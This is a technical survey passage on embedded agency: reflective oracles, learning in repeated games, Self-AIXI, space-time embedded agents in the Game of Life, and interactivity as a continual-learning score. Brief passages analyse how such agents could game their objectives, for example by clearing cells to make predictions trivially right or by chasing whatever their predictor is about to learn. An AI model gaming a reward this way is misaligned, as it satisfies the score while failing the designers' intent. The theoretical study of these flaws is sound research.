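In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that the two players choose heads. For the first player, U(1) = s₂ and U(0) = 1 − s₂, so E outputs 1 with probability s₂. For the second player, the corresponding probability is 1 − s₁. If s₂ were greater than 1/2, the first player would always choose heads, and the second player would then always choose tails, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming s₂ is less than 1/2 also leads to a contradiction, so s₂ = 1/2. The same reasoning gives s₁ = 1/2. The players reach the Nash equilibrium through the oracle's randomness, without a built-in instruction to randomize.

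Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it. For example, if two drivers each choose a side of the road and only want to avoid a collision, one oracle makes both keep left and another makes both keep right. The theory does not determine which oracle the drivers have.

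### A class that contains its own best replies

Fallenstein and colleagues consider agents that already know the game and each other's programs. Wyeth and colleagues extend the method to players who have to learn. Their class consists of every strategy that a program with access to a fixed reflective oracle can carry out, including all computable strategies. This class satisfies the grain-of-truth condition.

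First, the class contains a weighted mixture of its strategies that dominates each of them, so a player can use the mixture as a prior over what an opponent might do. The mixture must be a complete predictor, even though the weights may sum to less than one. Its program ensures this by querying the oracle about the mixture's own probabilities for the moves so far and using them to calculate the next forecast.

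Second, a player who holds these beliefs has a best reply in the same class. The player finds it by comparing actions with an oracle question like the one above, and any answer is acceptable in a tie. Estimating the value of each action is not enough, because no finite precision can establish that two actions are exactly equally good.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies. In any computable repeated game, the players almost surely reach a point after which their play stays close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round eventually choose heads about half the time. Wyeth and colleagues find this surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best reply and so has no reason to randomize.

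Nachbar's theorem does not rule this out, because the class fails his third condition. The proof is a diagonal argument, a method usually used to show that predictors fail. In round t, a strategy queries the oracle for what the tth program on a list of all programs would do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so this strategy is certain to differ from each of them in at least one round.

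In reply to Foster and Young, Wyeth and colleagues point out that their class is countable, which rules out changing the payoffs by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the freedom in how the oracle answers questions about programs that never finish can shift the players' beliefs just enough to make two actions equally good. The players' willingness to randomize therefore depends on how the oracle settles these cases.

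### Games the players do not know

Wyeth and colleagues also do not assume that players know the game, or even that they know other players exist. Each player sees only its own actions, observations and rewards, and gives positive weight to every environment that a program with access to the oracle could produce. These include the true environment, which consists of the game and the other players.

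Accurate beliefs are no longer enough, because a Bayesian player may consider exploration too dangerous. Meulemans and colleagues describe a player who is convinced that any change in behaviour would bring a catastrophically low reward. The player therefore never tries anything else and never observes anything that contradicts this belief.

Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The player draws one environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, then draws again. Each period lasts until the rewards after it make up only a small fraction of the total weight of future rewards. For example, if each reward counts 1% less than the one before and the fraction is 10%, the period lasts 230 steps. The fraction shrinks over time, so the periods grow longer.

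Wyeth and colleagues prove that some limit-computable strategies of this kind work in every computable game with any number of players. For every ε, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of the best reply tends to 1. The theorem requires prior weights that sum to 1 and that a program can compute to any chosen precision. The weights 2^(−K) of the Solomonoff mixture do not qualify, because a player drawing an environment with those weights might never finish the draw.

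### Self-AIXI

The same class helps with an agent that predicts itself. Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in 2023. It has one mixture over environments and another over policies, and uses the policy mixture to predict its own future behaviour. While AIXI works out the best action for every future situation, Self-AIXI considers only its next action and assumes that it will then behave as the policy mixture predicts.

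Suppose one option pays 0.6, and the other leads to two buttons, one of which pays 1 and the other nothing. If AIXI knows which button pays, it values the second option at 1. If Self-AIXI's self-model gives only a 50% chance that it will press the correct button, it values that option at 0.5 and takes the 0.6. Once experience in similar situations has raised the forecast to 90%, it chooses the buttons. As its behaviour improves, it expects better behaviour from itself, which can lead to further improvements.

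Catt and colleagues gave conditions under which Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's. One condition is that the agent's own policy belongs to the class its self-model covers, but they did not construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues proved that the strategies computable with a reflective oracle form such a class. Convergence also requires the policy to be "reasonable off-policy". According to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown that this technical condition holds for any combination of policies and environments.

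### One prior over agent and world

Because Self-AIXI has two separate mixtures, its own actions provide no evidence about other agents. In the theory of Meulemans and colleagues, each hypothesis is instead a "universe", which assigns probabilities to the agent's actions and percepts together. An agent can then learn about others by observing itself, if it thinks they may be similar.

The main example is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other gets none. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one point more, so the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. But if the players are certain to make the same choice, cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1.

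In a repeated version, the agents do not know that they are copies. Each gives probability α to the hypothesis that the other runs the same program, and probability 1 − α to the hypothesis that the other's program is an independent draw from the same prior. Each cares only about the current round. Cooperating gains one point if the other is a copy and loses one point if it is not, so an agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

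Suppose both have defected for k rounds, and let mₖ be the prior probability that a randomly drawn program would do so against a defector. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the other is a copy as

α / (α + (1 − α) · mₖ).

For example, let α = 0.2. Suppose that a tenth of all programs, by weight, always defect against a defector, and that after each round, half of the others that are still defecting stop.

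| Rounds of mutual defection | mₖ | Probability that the other is a copy | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | defect |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | defect |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.43 | defect |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.54 | cooperate |

Both agents cooperate from the fourth round on. If α were 1/11 or less, they would defect forever, because even a long run of mutual defection could be a coincidence between two programs that always defect.

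Like joint AIXI, these agents treat their own actions as evidence. An agent that considered only the effects of its actions would defect even against an agent it knew to be its copy. Meulemans and colleagues add that evidential reasoning fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions.

They define the outcome of such reasoning as a subjective embedded equilibrium, which has two conditions:

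- Each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, with its actions counted as evidence.
- Each agent's forecasts of what will happen match the true probabilities.

In the approximate version, the forecasts may differ from the true probabilities by up to ε. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents in repeated games converge to approximate equilibria of this kind if their priors have a grain of truth and rule out no history. If the agents' beliefs about themselves and others are independent, these equilibria reduce to the approximate Nash equilibria of Kalai and Lehrer.

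The conditions do not determine what an agent should believe about actions it never takes. Suppose both twins always cooperate. If each believes that the other would defect if it did, cooperation is the best choice. If each believes that the other would cooperate regardless, it expects to earn 3 points by defecting. While both cooperate, neither can observe which belief is correct. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the prior determines which equilibrium the agents reach.

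Meulemans and colleagues defend priors that favour similar agents by appealing to simplicity. A universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs of the same length. They measure the similarity that a prior w attributes to a universe, made up of policy π and environment ν, as

S = log (w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν))).

In the twin example with α = 0.2, suppose a program has weight 1/1,000. The universe with two copies of it has weight 0.0002008, compared with 0.000001 under independent beliefs, so S is 7.65 bits. The bound on the agent's total expected log loss in that universe falls by the same amount, from 19.9 bits to 12.3. These are upper bounds, so the actual losses may differ less, or not at all.

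### A universal predictor that its own hypotheses can consult

To get a grain of truth for all computable universes, Meulemans and colleagues need a class of universes that also includes those containing their agents. They call the resulting theory embedded universal predictive intelligence. One version uses a reflective oracle, and the other uses a new kind of oracle that answers queries about a single predictor, the reflective universal inductor.

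This inductor is a Solomonoff-style mixture of programs, each of which can query the inductor's own predictions. A query specifies a history h, a bit b and a number p, and the answer is whether the inductor gives b a probability greater than p after h. As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random when that probability equals p. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an inductor exists.

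| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of each question | any program that uses the oracle | the inductor's own forecast |
| Programs that never finish | the oracle fills in the missing probability arbitrarily | the missing probability is left out |
| Priors | may differ between agents | the same for all agents |
| Questions per output | no limit | a limit set before the first question |
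| Planning | unlimited horizon | a fixed number of steps |

With either method, the predictor's forecasts almost surely converge to the true probabilities in every universe in the class. Some of these universes contain several agents that use the same predictor, so the agents come to predict themselves and each other correctly.

An agent can compensate for the limit on planning by relying on its self-model for everything beyond its last planned step. Suppose it plans five steps ahead. Once the self-model has learned to predict the results of this planning, planning five steps again has the effect of planning ten, and each further round of learning extends this effect. Under additional assumptions, Meulemans and colleagues show that such agents approach optimal planning over an unlimited horizon.

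### Unlimited computation and a shared oracle

None of these agents could run on a real machine. The search for a reflective oracle is an algorithm, but at stage 10 it must consider 1,025 possible probabilities for each of ten questions, or about 10^30 combinations. Nothing indicates how long an answer will take to settle, and the convergence theorems set no limit on the agents' computing time. Fallenstein and colleagues accept that real agents have limited resources, but argue that an ideal model can separate the problems those limits cause from the problems of being part of the environment. The theory therefore provides an ideal model for embedded agents, as the Solomonoff mixture does for prediction from outside the environment.

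The assumption that all agents share one oracle is harder to defend. Each oracle answers questions only about programs that use that same oracle. In the two-driver example, suppose one driver's oracle leads to keeping left and the other's leads to keeping right. Each driver wrongly expects the other to do the same, and they collide. Drivers who met repeatedly could learn from this, but in a single encounter the shared oracle provides the coordination that the theory was supposed to explain. A shared prior may not be enough either, because it might have more than one reflective universal inductor. Meulemans and colleagues do not know whether it can.

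Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of a shared oracle is hard to justify for separate players. They consider it reasonable for an agent that predicts itself, since the agent can use one oracle for its beliefs about both its own policy and the environment. The environment need not use the oracle, as long as it belongs to the class of environments the agent considers. More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind, might share something like an oracle. A reflective oracle is one model of how people end the regress of reasoning about each other.

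The theory also does not cover agents that improve or damage their own programs. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents compare actions by changing only the output of their decision procedure. The convergence theorems of Meulemans and colleagues assume that the true universe always combines the agent's policy with an environment that responds to it, and that the agent always chooses actions by the same rule. The agent may still consider universes in which its behaviour changes.

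## Predictors computed by their own environment

Agents with a reflective oracle can predict a world that contains them, but the oracle operates outside that world. On a real machine, computing is a physical process with side effects. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a game with a box of ten prizes. An agent can take one prize, or do a very long calculation to crack the box open and take all ten. But if the agent gives off too much heat while computing, a thermometer in the box triggers the destruction of all the prizes. The reward depends on both the agent's action and how much it computes, so a model that puts the computing outside the world cannot describe this game.

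In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring had already proposed a model in which the world carries out every step of the agent's computation. They begin with an agent outside the world and move its parts inside one at a time.

### Moving the agent into the world

Their starting point combines two older ideas. The first is Shane Legg's measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by the weighted average reward that AIXI maximizes, though an actual AIXI would compute forever without acting. The second, bounded optimality, takes the machine into account. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), call a program bounded-optimal if no other program for the same machine does better on average in a given set of environments. Suppose a mail-sorting machine has three procedures for reading addresses, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of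 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter arrives after 6 seconds, the best program uses the 5-second procedure, because the 7-second one would finish too late.

A machine with finite memory always has a bounded-optimal program, since only finitely many programs fit in its memory. That program can be hard to find because there are so many candidates. Russell and Subramanian's example is a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which can hold any one of about 2^67,000,000 programs.

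Orseau and Ring's first agent has t̃ computing steps per turn and l̃ bits of memory. On each turn it outputs an action and the program it will run on the next turn, so it can rewrite its own code, which the environment cannot change.

Orseau and Ring's "space-embedded" agent keeps its code and memory in the world. It proposes its next program, but the world determines which program it gets. For example, people might install a better program, or an accident might erase the current one. The agent can in principle predict such changes, which AIXI cannot. It also needs no separate channels for actions and observations, because the world can read and write its memory directly.

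An environment with access to an agent's code can reward that agent differently from all others. For every agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Therefore, no agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment, even in the long run.

The space-embedded agent still relies on an external device that runs its code instantly, however long the calculation. The "space-time-embedded" agent has no such device, so it can compute only as much as the world computes for it.

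### The value of an initial program

Orseau and Ring define the value of this last agent by

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · (γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)),

where the sum runs over all possible πₜ. The symbols have the following meanings:

- πₜ is the string of bits in the agent's part of the world at step t, including its program and its memory.
- ρ gives the probability of each next string, given all the earlier ones. It represents the laws of the world, or the designers' beliefs about them.
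- u is the utility, from 0 to 1, that the designers assign to the history so far.
- γₜ is the weight of step t. The weights add up to 1, which keeps the total value finite.
- V is the expected value of all the steps still to come.

The best agent is the initial string π₁ with the highest V(π₁) among those of at most l̃ bits.

Orseau and Ring's formula takes a single maximum, over initial strings, whereas AIXI's takes a maximum over actions at every step. Once the initial string is chosen, ρ determines everything that follows. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the programmers who write π₁ make a genuine choice, but add that the programmers are also part of the world.

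The time limit t̃ has dropped out because the environment determines how much computation happens between steps. The length limit l̃ is still needed because the best initial program might otherwise be infinitely long. It corresponds to the number of bits the programmers are prepared to write and applies only to π₁, so the agent may grow or shrink afterwards. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a finite environment would make even this limit unnecessary.

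Orseau and Ring illustrate the formula with Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of an infinite grid is either alive or dead, and its next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. If l̃ is 10,000, the designers can fill a square of 100 by 100 cells, while the cells outside may be in any state. The designers choose a pattern in the square as the agent's "heart". The utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can enter the square and destroy the heart, so the agent has to find ways to avoid them. The rules of the game are deterministic, so the probabilities in ρ reflect uncertainty about the cells outside.

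Suppose the steps after the start have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the heart of a passive pattern survives each step with probability 0.5, the pattern's value is 1/3. If a pattern detects and avoids most gliders, so that its heart survives each step with probability 0.9, its value is about 0.82.

The surviving agent may have to predict gliders, but the formula rewards prediction only as far as it helps the heart. The agent need not represent its utility function. The formula also avoids self-reference, because it scores each program by what happens when the world runs it. The best program may or may not model itself, depending on which works better.

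The agent's boundary may not last, because its core may drift away from the original square and its cells may mix with those around them. After the first step, πₜ is really the part of the world that the utility function depends on. The designers can make this part as large as the entire grid, for instance to reward the agent for the total number of live cells.

### Too few assumptions

To use the formula, someone has to supply ρ, and Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight" into it. Soares objects that a model taking the beliefs in ρ as given explains little about how an embedded agent could learn about its world.

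Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture all the problems of embedding, but they doubt that so few assumptions make a useful theory. The formula assigns a value to every string of bits, including strings that compute nothing, and does not show what the best ones have in common. AIXI's formula at least describes how an ideal agent learns and plans. Orseau and Ring partly agree, accepting that for specialized AI systems their framework may be a step back from bounded optimality because it hides the exchange of actions and observations. For general AI, they consider it more important that the world computes the agent and can destroy it.

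Choosing a utility function for a predictor inside the world is also difficult. Soares asks whether such a predictor should get credit for building new sensors, or for making its environment easier to predict. In the Game of Life, the utility could be 1 whenever a cell in the agent's memory matches the next state of some cell outside the agent. An agent could then score 1 every time by clearing the area around that outside cell and always predicting "dead". Proper scoring rules also give forecasters who can influence events an incentive to make those events easier to predict.

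Soares also explains why a time bound does not let the Solomonoff mixture model a world that contains it. A predictor that considers only programs of fewer than l bits that run for at most t steps per turn needs more than t steps per turn to run them all. Any world that computes this predictor also needs more than t steps per turn, so the predictor assigns probability zero to every world that could contain it.

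Agents that reason by logical proof still face this difficulty. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study an agent that treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. With one simple approach, the agent can put off an important task forever because it proves every day that a later version will do it. With another, it cannot justify even obviously safe changes to its own program.

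### A world bigger than any agent in it

A more recent model adds the assumptions that Orseau and Ring left out. It comes from research on continual learning, which studies systems that never stop learning, and builds on Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's "big world hypothesis" of 2024. As *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, the hypothesis holds that the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so it always seems to the agent to be changing. Learning then means tracking the world instead of memorizing it, as *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) puts it. For example, a forecaster who can remember only one number cannot store the usual temperature for every day of the year, but can do fairly well by predicting that tomorrow will be as warm as today.

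Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, express the hypothesis through an explicit limit. The agent's memory may contain at most c units of information about the past. Its error is its average extra log loss compared with a forecaster who remembers everything and knows the true probabilities. They ask for test environments with two properties:

- Extra capacity always helps substantially, with the lowest possible error shrinking in proportion to 1/c^k for some positive k. If k = 1, ten times the capacity cuts the error to a tenth.
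- The best agent with limited capacity never stops learning.

The example is Rule 110, a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. Like the Game of Life, it can carry out any computation. In the experiment, a neural network saw 16 of 32 cells and predicted those cells' states up to 16 steps ahead. The hidden cells' influence spreads into the visible ones from both ends by one cell per step, so after eight steps it can reach all 16. For the longer forecasts, doubling the network's capacity roughly halved the error.

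In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object that a limit on information is hard to measure and enforce outside simple cases. They instead derive the limit from the fact that the world computes the agent.

Their world is a "universal-local environment" of infinitely many cells. Each cell holds one of finitely many symbols, and only finitely many cells are non-blank at any time. The environment is universal because it can run any program, and local because each cell's next state depends only on a finite set of nearby cells, by the same rule everywhere. Locality limits how fast influence can spread. In the Game of Life, which is both universal and local, predicting a cell one step ahead requires its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Predicting it two steps ahead requires the states of the 24 surrounding cells as well as its own, and ten steps ahead,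 440.

The agent is a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states, and occupies some of the cells as input, output and internal cells. If the internal state is θ and the input is x, the agent outputs π(x; θ) and moves to state u(x; θ). In a learning system, θ includes the adjustable parameters and u is the learning rule. The world's rule computes both π and u, and may take many steps to complete one step of the agent.

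Lewandowski and colleagues assume that the input cells form a complete boundary, so that during one step of the agent, nothing outside can affect its internal cells except through the input. The agent's next state then depends only on x and θ. The world as a whole follows a fixed rule, but the agent observes only its input cells. This makes the world a partially observable Markov decision process with infinitely many possible states. In this standard model, the environment's next state depends on its current state and the agent's action, and the agent observes only part of the state.

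The agent is always smaller than the world it is part of, so the model doesn't need a separate limit on the agent's memory. For example, an agent with ten internal cells, each alive or dead, has 1,024 internal states. If its input never changes, its output must start repeating within 1,024 steps. A larger agent can produce longer patterns, but it is still finite, whereas the world can run computations that no finite automaton can.

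The proof restores part of the boundary between agent and environment that Orseau and Ring removed. The agent always occupies the same cells, so it cannot drift across the grid as a heart pattern can. Anything that happens to the agent, including damage, counts as a reaction to an input.

### Interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues want a score for how well such an agent keeps adapting. They record its inputs and outputs as one long string, and define the interactivity over the next T steps as

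I = K(future) − K(future | past).

K(future) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the next T steps of behaviour, and K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that outputs those steps when given the earlier behaviour. Three agents that output one bit per step show how the score works. The figures are for T = 1,000 and omit small terms.

| Next 1,000 bits | K(future) | K(future given past) | Interactivity |
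|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| The last 1,000 coin tosses again | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Simple behaviour scores low because there is little to explain, and random behaviour scores low because the past does not help explain it. A high score requires complex behaviour that follows from what came before.

Lewandowski and colleagues argue that the highest interactivity an agent can reach grows with its capacity C and lies between αC − c and C + c, for some fraction α and constant c. For the lower bound, they describe an agent that stores part of its history and searches all possible futures for the one with the best score. For the upper bound, they argue that a description of the agent, which takes about C bits, is enough to describe its behaviour.

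The argument for the upper bound works only if the agent receives no outside input, because the recorded behaviour includes the inputs, which the agent does not produce. If the world repeatedly sends the same million random bits, even a tiny agent that ignores them has an interactivity of about a million bits over the next repetition.

The table also shows that a machine endlessly playing back a stored list of random bits scores very well. Few people would call that machine adaptive, so it is unclear what the score measures. Lewandowski and colleagues call the link between interactivity and adaptation a "thesis" because it is speculative and philosophical.

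### A frozen predictor and a learning one

No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity, so Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with prediction errors. The agent contains a predictor v, which forecasts a weighted sum of the agent's own future inputs and outputs. If b is the current behaviour and b′ is what follows, the error is

δ = b′ + γ · v(b′) − v(b),

where γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the more distant future counts. If γ = 0, the predictor forecasts only the next step.

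The score compares two copies of the predictor over the next T steps, one frozen as it is now and one that keeps learning. It is the sum of the frozen copy's squared errors minus the sum of the learning copy's. The frozen copy's errors stand in for K(future), and the learning copy's for K(future | past).

For example, suppose the predictor stores a single number, its forecast of the next output. The number is now 0, and the learning copy moves it halfway towards each new output.

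| Next four outputs | Frozen copy's squared errors | Learning copy's squared errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 30 | 9.8 | 20.2 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 4 | 6.7 | −2.7 |

In the second row, the frozen copy always forecasts 0, so its squared errors are 1, 4, 9 and 16. The learning copy forecasts 0, 0.5, 1.25 and 2.125, which are closer to the outputs overall. In the third row, learning makes the forecasts worse because each adjustment comes just before the output jumps back. The outputs in that row follow a very simple rule that this predictor cannot represent. The score therefore depends on the agent's own predictor, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, which depends on the shortest program of any kind.

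The agent learns a policy that raises this score. It uses a model to work out its next T outputs, measures both copies' errors, and adjusts the policy to increase the amount by which the frozen copy's error exceeds the learning copy's.

### Why the agent must not stop learning

In Theorem 2, Lewandowski and colleagues state that an agent seeking interactivity is limited by its capacity and that, if it stops learning, it does worse than it could. These two properties are close to the ones Kumar and colleagues had asked for.

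If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is zero. If the policy stops changing, the agent's behaviour follows a fixed rule, which the predictor can learn. Once it has, further learning no longer helps and the score falls towards zero. To keep its score up, the agent has to keep changing its behaviour in ways its predictor can learn.

The argument about the policy assumes that the predictor can learn the fixed rule. The one-number predictor could not learn a slow, endless cycle between 0 and 100, so the learning copy would stay ahead of the frozen one for most of the cycle, even though the policy never changes. A changing policy might still score higher, but the proof does not establish this.

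The theorem also covers automata in general, for which "learning" means any change of internal state. An automaton whose state never changes always gives the same output for the same input, so it can produce far less complex behaviour. But under this definition a simple counter counts as learning, and so does the machine that plays back a stored list.

### An agent that observes only itself

In the experiment, the agent has no outside world at all. Its only input is its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. The predictor is linear, meaning that each number it forecasts is a weighted sum of the current ones. The policy is a neural network of up to four layers. At each step, the program

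1. uses the policy to generate the next ten actions;
2. computes the errors of the frozen and learning predictors on these actions;
3. adjusts the policy once to increase the difference;
4. takes one real action and updates the predictor.

Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of policy network. Each layer of a deep linear network computes only weighted sums. The layers of a deep ReLU network also replace negative values with zero, which lets the network represent far more functions. A deep linear network can represent no more functions than a single linear layer, but its extra layers let training change the network's function faster.

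The deep linear network sustained its interactivity, while the ReLU network's collapsed. The linear network's actions resembled a wave whose shape kept changing. A fixed linear predictor could follow a short stretch of the wave, but only one that kept learning could follow it for longer. A wave makes sense because the program rescales each action to a fixed size, so the actions cannot keep growing like the 1, 2, 3, 4 in the table. The ReLU network's actions had no predictable structure.

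Making the linear network wider raised its interactivity slightly. Making it deeper raised it a lot, though the score also fluctuated more.

These results do not show that nonlinear networks are bad at continual learning in general. To adjust the policy, the program has to trace the effect of each change through ten actions, which for a four-layer policy amounts to training a network 40 layers deep. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that this can make training unstable and may partly explain the difference. The linear policy may also have had an advantage because the linear predictor can represent its behaviour more easily. Larger tests would need much more computation, which grows with the number of future actions times the square of the depth. Doubling both makes each adjustment take eight times as much computation.

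### Prediction of oneself and prediction of the world

Lewandowski and colleagues state that the goal of interactivity is not an accurate model of the world. Suppose it rains every other day, and a forecaster who only watches the weather has learned this pattern perfectly, with zero log loss and a perfect Brier score. The forecaster's interactivity score is still zero, because the frozen and learning copies of the predictor make the same forecasts. The agent in the experiment scores well above zero without knowing anything about the weather. Kumar and colleagues' measure would rank the forecaster above the agent on a test of the weather, because it counts only errors about what the environment does next.

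Interactivity can still depend on the outside world, because the recorded behaviour normally includes the agent's inputs. But the agent controls much of what it observes, and it can raise its score by seeking out whatever its predictor is about to learn. It has no reason to return to something it already predicts well, even if it is important, or to study something it needs to know but cannot learn quickly.

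Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that the score could nevertheless indicate a general ability. They speculate that an agent that can sustain a given level of interactivity can learn any behaviour with the same or lower interactivity, including behaviour that earns the most reward in some task. Their experiment does not test this, because it includes no other task. They also propose interactivity as an extra reward to encourage agents to explore ordinary environments. The agent would then have to estimate how its actions will affect its inputs, either by learning a model of the environment or learning to predict the interactivity score directly.
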